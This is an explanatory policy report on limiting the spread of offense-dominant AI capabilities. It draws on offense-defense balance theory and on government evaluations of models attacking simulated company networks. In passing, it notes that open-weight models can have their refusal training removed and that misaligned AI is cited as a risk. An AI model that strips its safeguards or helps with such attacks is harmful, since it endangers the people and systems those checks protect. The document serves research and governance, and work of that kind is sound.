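# Limiting the Spread of Offense-Dominant AI Capabilities While Sharing Beneficial Ones

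## Why treat some AI capabilities differently from others?

Selective control of artificial intelligence is the idea that governments and developers should hold back AI capabilities that mainly help attackers and spread those that help defenders or have other benefits. The usual model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that this regime fosters stability between states and also redistributes the benefits of nuclear energy. AI is harder to control this way, mainly because a reactor and a warhead are separate objects, while a single AI model may be able both to repair software and to break into it.

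### Capabilities, models and dual use

A model is a trained computer program. A capability is something the model can do, together with how well it can do it under given conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses roughly this definition. One language model has many capabilities, such as translating Swahili, drafting contracts, debugging code and answering questions about virology. It may answer the virology questions well only when it has search tools or more computing time. The distinction between a model and its capabilities matters because a ban on releasing or exporting a model restricts access to all of them, translation as well as virology.

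Some AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding software flaws is a clear example, because the same search can help someone repair a flaw or break in through it. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, Google's agent Big Sleep reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw. By then, criminal and state-linked groups were also using general-purpose AI in their operations.

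The other standard example is the design of proteins and other molecules. Models such as AlphaFold 3 predict molecular structures, and researchers can adapt them to find where a drug would bind. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI techniques to search for toxic molecules instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the search produced 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules that the software rated as far more toxic. A predicted molecule must still be made before it can harm anyone, so the episode is weak evidence about how near a weapon was, but it is better evidence of how similar a search for poisons is to a search for medicines.

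A defender who finds a software flaw is at least on the way to fixing it, but one who learns of a new toxin may have no countermeasure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for agents designed with a weaker one. In this report, a capability is offense-dominant if its spread helps attackers more than defenders can reasonably offset.

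### How a capability reaches other people

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors by any route. The routes differ mainly in what the developer can still do afterwards.

When a company offers a model over the internet, the model stays on computers the company controls. Users send requests through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The company can monitor this traffic. It can also update the safety filters, revoke a user's access or shut the whole system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. The leading companies rely heavily on this control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists content classifiers, which screen inputs and outputs, and enforcement of use policies among their usual protections.

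A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Models whose weights anyone may download, called open-weight models, come with "no undo button", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Hosting sites can delete a dangerous file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users. But people who already have a copy keep it, and they can remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Open-weight models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to a foreign company, and a developer can adapt one to a minority language that no big firm serves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that keeping some models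 closed could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, and the *Singapore Consensus* puts it at several months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in the company's own tests of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons.

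Theft has the same result without the developer's consent, and the stolen models would probably be stronger, since closed models are more capable on average. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. They cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years.

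In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". The developer doesn't need to break in to get those answers, and ordinary access to the teacher may be enough. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that a broadly deployed model may be difficult to protect from imitation.

Others can also develop a capability independently, without copying it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that took $100 million of computing to train would take $1 million four years later. Leaked know-how would let others do this sooner, which is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls for developers to guard algorithmic insights as well as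 weights.

Something like this may have happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered so dangerous for computer security that it gave access only to selected organizations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. If the benchmarks are a fair guide, the similar results are also evidence that one company's restraint does not by itself keep a capability scarce.

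### The actors

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries that host the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. As of January 2025, these were mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Frontier states and the companies in them largely decide what there is to share. Lagging states can rely on foreign systems or spend heavily on their own. They fear dependence because a supplier can withdraw access, or threaten to do so, to get concessions on other issues.

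Companies do most AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this creates an opportunity for governance, because states can break treaties with some freedom, whereas even a technologically backward country can fine a multinational such as Google billions of dollars. They doubt the opportunity will last, because governments may try to catch up once they notice how far they have fallen behind the companies.

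Emery-Xu and colleagues fear that AI could give small groups and individuals the means of massive destruction. Deterrence works on a government because it has territory, an economy and a population to lose, and because its victims can often tell who attacked them. A small group may have no fixed location and leave no trace, and some groups would welcome retaliation. The threat of prison still deters many ordinary criminals, so deterrence is weakest against people who do not care what happens to them afterwards. The main options against them are to keep the capability out of their reach or to limit the damage it can do.

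Support for a restriction depends partly on whom it targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes spread to "rogue or incautious actors", who might cause an artificial pandemic or a major cyberattack, from spread to foreign adversaries, which could weaken the lead of American companies. Nearly every government wants to prevent such a pandemic, but far fewer want to preserve the American lead. If a regime pursues both aims, lagging states will suspect that it is meant to keep them behind, and they will be partly right.

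### Reasons to share

Benefit sharing means giving other states AI access, computing power, knowledge or revenue. The simplest argument for it is that it could improve welfare. Dennis and colleagues note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and that advanced AI could raise productivity and improve health care and education in the countries where they live. AI use is very uneven so far. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remains below 10%. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) fear that billions of people will miss out if present trends continue.

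Markets may spread some beneficial AI capabilities without deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the objections to benefit sharing, and they note that the main chatbots were already available in most countries by January 2025. But availability helps little if someone lacks a computer or a reliable internet connection, and Ho and colleagues doubt that access would achieve much without education and infrastructure.

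Sharing AI capabilities can also benefit the country that shares them. Computer worms and epidemics cross borders, so a country is safer when its neighbors can defend themselves with AI that detects intrusions or spots outbreaks early. Dennis and colleagues compare this with satellite tracking data, which the United States shares with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit.

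States without advanced AI have little reason to agree to limits on building it, and each may hope that others will bear the burden of common safety rules. If access to the technology depends on following those rules, a state that breaks them has something to lose.

### Reasons to restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI altogether. It cites the dangers of misuse by malicious actors, geopolitical instability and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behavior conflicts with human intentions. Milder proposals cite much the same dangers, but list accidents of every kind instead of misalignment.

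Concern about misuse already shapes what companies do. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were responding to uncertainty more than to demonstrated danger, but a company that waits for proof may not get it until after the model's weights are public.

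An AI capability may destabilize relations between states even if terrorists never acquire it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop that suggested near-term AI could undermine nuclear stability, even between the United States and China. A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to build more weapons or to strike early. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) gathers papers on whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost all mental work, would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. The answer affects whom to restrict, because if the nuclear balance is at stake, the leading states themselves need limits, and rules that only keep the technology from others would not address the danger.

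AI systems can cause accidents even when no one intends harm. Ho and colleagues observe that it is hard to make a system act as intended in unfamiliar circumstances, and that as systems improve, people are tempted to use them where mistakes do more harm. As AI capabilities spread, more people operate them, some carelessly, and competition gives even careful operators a motive to cut corners.

Sharing can intensify that competition. Dennis and colleagues describe models of an AI race in which the leader gives technology to a laggard. This narrows the gap and improves the laggard's chance of winning, so the laggard enters a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

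### One model, many uses

A government cannot easily restrict an AI system's dangerous capabilities and share the rest, because the most useful systems are general-purpose and their abilities draw on the same underlying skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. Hacking is largely programming, so it is difficult to build a model that can program but cannot hack.

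Ho and colleagues foresee the same problem for any international body that wants to use AI for protection. A system good enough to guard against dangerous AI would probably be built from a highly capable general-purpose model, and it would be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands.

Restrictions can still be useful even if they don't permanently stop a capability from spreading. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that controls on computing power may influence when a capability becomes available, to whom and for what purpose, but may not determine whether it eventually spreads. On that view, society has to use any delay to prepare.

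### Why one country's rules do not suffice

Suppose a country forbids its companies to release a model that is good at designing toxins. A company elsewhere could still publish the weights of a similar model, and someone in a third country could download them and use them to harm people in the first. Ho and colleagues conclude from such cases that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 agreed that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature", a passage that *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) quotes. The record in biosecurity gives little reason to expect that countries will each fill the gaps on their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote a biosecurity initiative's finding that 94% of countries have no national oversight measures for dual-use research.

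Competition between countries makes the gaps harder to close. A government may want every country to regulate AI but still refuse to go first, and opponents of AI regulation already argue that it would hurt national competitiveness.

A single country can do more if it controls something the others need. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States has used this bottleneck to limit China's access, but as Dennis and colleagues point out, it had to coordinate with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training one, so export controls on chips offer much weaker protection once the model's weights are public.

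## What makes a technology favor attackers or defenders?

A government that wants to hold back capabilities that favor attackers needs a way to identify them. Scholars of war have studied a version of this problem for decades under the name "offense-defense balance", which compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or withstand the attack. Most of their theory is about armies and territory, and only some of it applies to software, pathogens and AI.

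### Jervis's two variables

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its standard form in 1978. He started from the security dilemma, in which one country arms only to protect itself, but its neighbors can't be sure of that, so they arm too, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Jervis thought two variables explained much of why this happens in some periods and not in others.

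According to Jervis, offense has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. This depends partly on whether it takes more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. It also depends on timing, because with some weapons the side that strikes first does much better than the side that waits.

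The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fort is clearly defensive because it cannot move, but most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they look purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to arrive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. At disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought the joke went too far. Most delegates at those talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack.

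Together the two variables produce four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous. States that only want safety arm like aggressors, and each has a reason to strike first. | Arming for safety still alarms the neighbors, but less, and several states can often be secure at once. |
| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions by what they buy, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. Attacking may still pay. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and attacks rarely succeed. |

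Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders misjudged the technology. They had seen Prussia win wars quickly and easily, and expected future wars to go the same way. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis believed that if governments had known this in advance, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can therefore do as much damage as the balance itself, which is a reason to be careful about declaring that AI favors attackers.

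An AI system that finds software flaws belongs in the top row of the table. A foreign government that learns of such a system cannot tell from it whether the owner means to repair programs or break into them. This ambiguity also makes arms control harder. Jervis pointed out that if offensive and defensive weapons differ and nobody wants a war, the obvious treaty bans the weapons useful for attack and permits the rest. President Roosevelt proposed roughly that in 1933. Few such treaties exist, which Jervis thought might be because states do not always want their rivals to be secure, or because they have trouble telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. Both problems would apply to a treaty on AI.

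Most writers on the offense-defense balance think that an offensive advantage makes the world more dangerous. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe 2024) disputes part of this. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small, cheap force is enough to deter an attack. As the balance shifts toward offense, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. But the model covers two governments that weigh gains against losses, so we can learn little from it about a capability that reaches thousands of small groups.

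### The balance as a cost ratio

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker would need to capture territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio means a stronger defense.

Suppose a country has border defenses that cost $10 billion, and a neighbor would need $30 billion of forces to get through them. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 3. If cheap drones cut the neighbor's cost to $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5. The border is then much less safe than it was, even though defense could still be said to have the advantage because attacking costs more than defending.

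The ratio compares prices and does not predict who wins. A country with $100 billion to spend may conquer its neighbor even at a ratio of 3. Similarly, a small hospital can lose to a criminal gang even where a dollar of defense goes further than a dollar of attack, because the hospital has so little to spend on security.

The drones in this example helped the attacker, but they could have helped the defender. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's approach to Taiwan and argue that drones could strengthen the island's defense by wearing down an invading force and complicating its supply lines. They say this depends on cheap procurement, factories that can keep producing under pressure, and changes in how the armed forces fight. The drones are much the same in both cases, so the difference must come from who uses them, where and how well.

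### Can anyone read the balance off a technology?

Jack Levy, a political scientist, argued in 1984 that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to be useful in theory. Scholars had used it to mean the ease of conquest, the character of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. These meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same technology, most clearly with nuclear missiles. They seem to favor offense because no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but Jervis treated the result as equivalent to a strong defense because a country that attacks will be destroyed in return and so has no reason to try.

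Glaser and Kaufmann reply to this kind of criticism. They settle on one definition, the cost ratio, and argue that critics have exaggerated how hard it is to measure. Their method assumes that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so a general's mistakes are not attributed to the technology. It also applies to a particular attacker and defender. Military planners already estimate how a campaign between two countries would go, and the same kind of analysis can be used to estimate the ratio.

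Keir Lieber, another political scientist, found in 2000 that the historical record did not fit well with the common view that technologies of movement help attackers and technologies of firepower help defenders. He examined railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Railroads carry an invading army to the border, but they also carry the defender's reserves to wherever the line is breaking. Tanks led the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, but a French armored reserve in the right place could have cut it off. Lieber also found little sign that leaders had gone to war because of their beliefs about the balance between offense and defense.

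Proponents of the theory partly answer this objection by looking at a weapon's net effect. Even when both sides have tanks, what matters is how an attack would go compared with how it would go if neither side had them. Glaser has proposed a similar comparison for classifying weapons as offensive or defensive. This test is better than looking at the weapon alone, but using it means conceding much of Lieber's point, because the answer then depends on geography, the opponents and how they fight, and can't be determined from the weapon's design.

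To apply the same comparison to AI, one can ask whether hospital networks would be safer if criminals and the hospitals' software suppliers both had a certain model than if neither had it. The answer might change as suppliers issue repairs faster, even if the model stays the same. Calling an AI capability offense-dominant is therefore a forecast about what will happen when it spreads in the world as it is. People can reasonably disagree about the forecast, and it can go out of date.

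### When the attacker is a small group

Classical theory assumes that the attacker is a state that wants territory. A terrorist cell or a ransomware gang usually doesn't want to hold anything. Its success depends on how much damage it can do or how much money it can extort, which a ratio based on the cost of conquest doesn't measure. It is more useful to compare the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the cost of protecting every potential target, since defenders may have to secure every hospital even if an attacker picks only one.

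Small groups are also harder to deter than governments. Where one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, the number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose 1,000 groups each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. Each group will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 63%.

Attackers also differ in what they lack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes between nation-states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders. States already have large teams and some of the most advanced tools. Terrorists may have money, but they have historically had little technical skill. Insiders need less skill because they already have access. An AI system that supplies expertise would therefore help terrorists the most, and might make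 little difference to states and insiders.

In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took this line of thought to its extreme with his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would want to do it, so cities could hardly survive. Physics happens to make nuclear weapons difficult to build, but no one knew that before doing the science.

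Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its hardest cooperation problems, and people have many different motives, including some very destructive ones. Leaving this condition would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In the most extreme version, authorities would watch everyone all the time.

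The hypothesis describes a black ball without showing that the urn contains one. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, although Bostrom can reply that this could also be luck. A world government with total surveillance might also be a catastrophe itself, and a hard one to undo. Bostrom acknowledged this danger and offered the hypothesis as a reason to examine these powers, without claiming that they would be worth having all things considered.

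Another objection is that new technologies do not arrive one at a time. A cheap way to make a pathogen may be disastrous in a city with no defenses but manageable in one with clean indoor air and early detection. If societies can influence the order in which inventions arrive, they may be able to get the protection first. Bostrom has long favored this approach himself, so it is better seen as a cheaper alternative to surveillance, where it works, than as a refutation of his argument.

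Average effects can hide the risk of a rare catastrophe. A capability could reduce ordinary crime and save money for most defenders, yet still raise the chance of a very rare attack that kills millions. Two governments could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about policy. One that looked only at the average would spread the capability, while one worried mainly about the worst case would hold it back.

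### Why more investment can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the cost ratio between attack and defense often changes as both sides invest more. If $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million may not offset $2 million. In their simple models, growth in investment by both sides first favors the attacker and later favors the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

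Extra investment can help defenders most when it closes gaps in their defenses. A wall that covers half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. The Maginot Line, a series of French fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian border, and the Germans took advantage of this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who give this example, think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

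In one model of an invasion, how many attackers break through depends on the size of the armies, even when the two sides are equal. The attacker might break through at any of ten points, but needs a local advantage of 2 to 1. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fit at one point. If both armies have one unit, the model's formula gives a breakthrough of 0.8 units. At two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. At five units each, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot bring more than twice that.

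Software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four of them in Windows. Garfinkel and Dafoe suppose that a system has N flaws and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect to hold

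A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and one unit of effort each, that is 0.9 flaws. It rises to 2.5 at five units each, drops back to 0.9 at nine and reaches zero at ten. At low levels of effort, the two sides search at random and rarely find the same thing, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. At high levels, the defender has found almost everything there is to find.

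The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's also depends on how much effort the defender puts in. To expect to find one usable flaw, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort if the defender puts in 1 unit, 2 units if the defender puts in 5, and 10 units if the defender puts in 9. The ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.4 and then rises back to 1.1, although the software and tools stay the same. It therefore makes little sense to describe this technology's balance between attack and defense without saying how much effort each side puts in.

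Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and it achieves something if it succeeds somewhere.

They think that defense against drone swarms may meet these conditions and that missile defense probably doesn't. They leave pathogen attacks for future work. Defense against pathogens may well fail the second condition, since nobody has a finite list of possible pathogens and defenders would have to develop a countermeasure to each one. Broad measures such as filtering indoor air would come closer to complete coverage, because they work against many airborne agents at once.

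Better AI tools for finding software flaws act like an increase in both sides' investment. Whether they help attackers or defenders depends partly on where the world is on the curve today, which is hard to know. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to benefit decisively if the tools become good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, but they consider the short-term effect ambiguous.

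### A worked example with patches

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a repair, called a patch, and someone then has to install it. A small extension of the model shows how much these steps matter. The numbers below are illustrative.

A system has N = 10 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds each one with probability d, independently of the attacker. The defender patches a share r of the flaws it finds. An attack succeeds if the attacker has found at least one flaw that the defender has not patched.

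The defender finds and patches a given flaw with probability rd, so the flaw stays open with probability 1 − rd. The attacker can use it with probability a(1 − rd). The attack fails only if this is true of none of the ten flaws, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a(1 − rd))^N.

| Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender finds each flaw (d) | Found flaws patched (r) | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
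| 1% | 1% | 100% | about 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | about 94% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | about 9% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | about 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | about 43% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | about 95% |

The top three rows reproduce offensive-then-defensive scaling. In each row, the attacker and defender have equally good tools. The system becomes much less safe as those tools improve from poor to mediocre, then becomes safe again as they improve to excellent.

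In the bottom three rows, the defender has a far better tool than the attacker, and the outcome depends almost entirely on patching. Even when 90% of discovered flaws are patched, the attacker gets in about four times in ten. Finding more flaws does little to make up for slow patching. With only half of the discovered flaws patched, raising the defender's discovery rate from 50% to 99% lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 99% to about 95%. So a policy that gives defenders an excellent flaw-finding model may achieve very little unless it also pays for people to fix what the model finds.

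Some of the example's assumptions unrealistically favor the attacker. Real networks have layers, and one flaw often gets an intruder through only the outermost layer. The two sides may also find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, especially if they use the same AI model. If both found exactly the same five flaws and the defender patched them all in time, the attacker would have none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise find that more overlap favors the defender, and they suggest that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human searchers do. The example also makes the defender's job unrealistically easy by assuming that no new flaws appear and that patching is finished before the attack begins.

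### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find. A researcher typically tells the software's maker first, allows some time for a patch and then tells everyone. The announcement may help attackers, but it also pressures the maker, warns users and teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake. Many AI researchers have drawn on this practice to argue for openness.

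Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that the case for publication does not automatically transfer from one field to another. In their framework, publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot understand and use it. If a criminal group already knows about a flaw, for example, publishing it tells the group nothing new but gives everyone else a chance to respond. Publication helps defenders more if it brings more people to work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can easily reach everyone who needs it.

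Software often meets these conditions. One company can write a patch, test it and send it to millions of machines over the internet, sometimes within days. The patch usually removes the flaw for good. Exceptions include machines that are hard to take offline, such as hospital scanners and factory controllers. For these, the patched share in the example above is likely to be low.

Defenders usually have a harder time responding to published attack methods in biology than in software. If someone publishes a method for making a virus more contagious, no one can update human immune systems the way a company updates software. A vaccine may take months or years to develop, test, manufacture and distribute, and some people will refuse it. Publication can still be right, as with the genome sequence of a virus that is already spreading. The sequence helps vaccine developers a great deal, and keeping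 it secret would not stop the outbreak.

Much AI misuse falls somewhere between these cases. Shevlane and Dafoe were particularly concerned about harms that work through people and institutions. If a new technique makes it easy to fake a relative's voice on the telephone, banks, families and courts will all have to change their habits, because no single software patch can fix the problem. They will do so at different speeds. Researchers can publish a detector for fake voices, but it protects only those who use it, and forgers can test their work against it. Which side gains in such cases depends on how quickly a remedy can spread, and developers deciding whether to publish often know less about that than about the technique itself.

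### One AI system, several balances

A general-purpose model can help with all of these things, so a single label for the whole model is misleading. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) states that a system can be offense-dominant in one field and defense-dominant in another. A model might help software companies repair programs faster than criminals can exploit them, while also helping forgers produce fake videos faster than anyone can debunk them.

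Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the defender, instead of comparing two rival states, and ask whether a model's release leaves society more exposed or better protected. They consider six factors: the model's raw capability, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has and what social conditions it meets. They contrast GPT-4, which OpenAI first gave to approved developers and then to a widening group, with BLOOM, a language model whose weights and code anyone could download. Two equally capable models could affect society differently if developers released one like GPT-4 and the other like BLOOM.

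Defenders need access to AI too. Corsi and colleagues note that people with poor internet connections or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI to protect themselves, while attackers can still reach them. Restricting a model to approved users can therefore weaken a community's defenses even as it reduces the number of attackers.

Corsi and colleagues also suggest that offensive uses often have a natural advantage, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. This is plausible for deepfakes, their main example, but less convincing as a general rule, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models a defender who can cover the whole attack surface may come out ahead. The six factors are best treated as a checklist. They are unweighted, so two analysts could apply all six to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

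Even within one field, technology may not consistently favor attackers or defenders. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 propositions about its general character. He then considered how AI might change each of them and identified 44 expected effects, some helpful to attackers and some to defenders. He describes these assessments as preliminary.

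Two of the arguments on Lohn's list can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. One is that attackers need only one success, and the other is that they must get through all of a target's defenses. A gang can try a thousand companies and needs only one of them to be careless, but at any given company it may have to steal a password, move through the network and avoid detection, and a failure at any stage can end the attack. AI that lets the gang try more companies with the same resources improves its chances of finding a careless one, while AI that monitors a network for intruders adds another stage at which the gang can fail.

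The answer also depends on what one measures. Lohn lists money spent, damage done, coercive influence and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. A country might suffer few destructive attacks only because it spends enormous sums on preventing them, so it would do well on damage but badly on spending. Spending is also hard to measure. Lohn reports that estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between $1,000 and $1 billion.

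For these reasons, Lohn doubts that defining a single offense-defense balance is feasible or even desirable. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether AI will shift the current situation toward offense or defense. Scholars have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favors offense, but the answer would not change the goal of developing technology and policies that help defense, because defenders want the balance to move their way whether they are winning or losing.

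This fits decisions about releasing AI better than a fixed label does. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether releasing it to particular users at a particular time would make successful attacks more or less likely, not whether cyberspace as a whole favors attackers. In the border example, the drones made the country less safe even though attacking still cost more than defending. A regulator who asked only which side had the advantage would have missed that change.

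But the value of a restriction depends on the severity of the harm as well as the direction of the change. Making website defacement slightly easier and making an engineered epidemic slightly easier both shift the balance toward offense. Nearly every website can be restored from a backup, so it would be hard to justify withholding a useful model from millions of people to prevent defacements. Preventing even a small increase in the probability of an engineered epidemic could justify giving up large benefits.

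## Which AI capabilities favor attackers, and how good is the evidence?

Whether an AI capability favors attackers depends on what models can do, how much uplift they give attackers, and whether defenders gain as much. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available means. Researchers can test a model's skill within days of getting access. Measuring uplift takes longer because it requires a comparison with people who attempt the same task without the model, and defenders' gains appear only after they have used the model for a while. Most published evidence is therefore about skill, but people often treat it as if it also settled the questions of uplift and defense.

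### Cyberattacks in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all 10 attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. This implies that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, a little over half the attack.

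The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. The model starts with access to the network, no security staff are watching, there is little defensive software, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

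Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Anthropic version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A regulator who approves or restricts a model by name should therefore expect its assessment of the model to go out of date even if the name stays the same.

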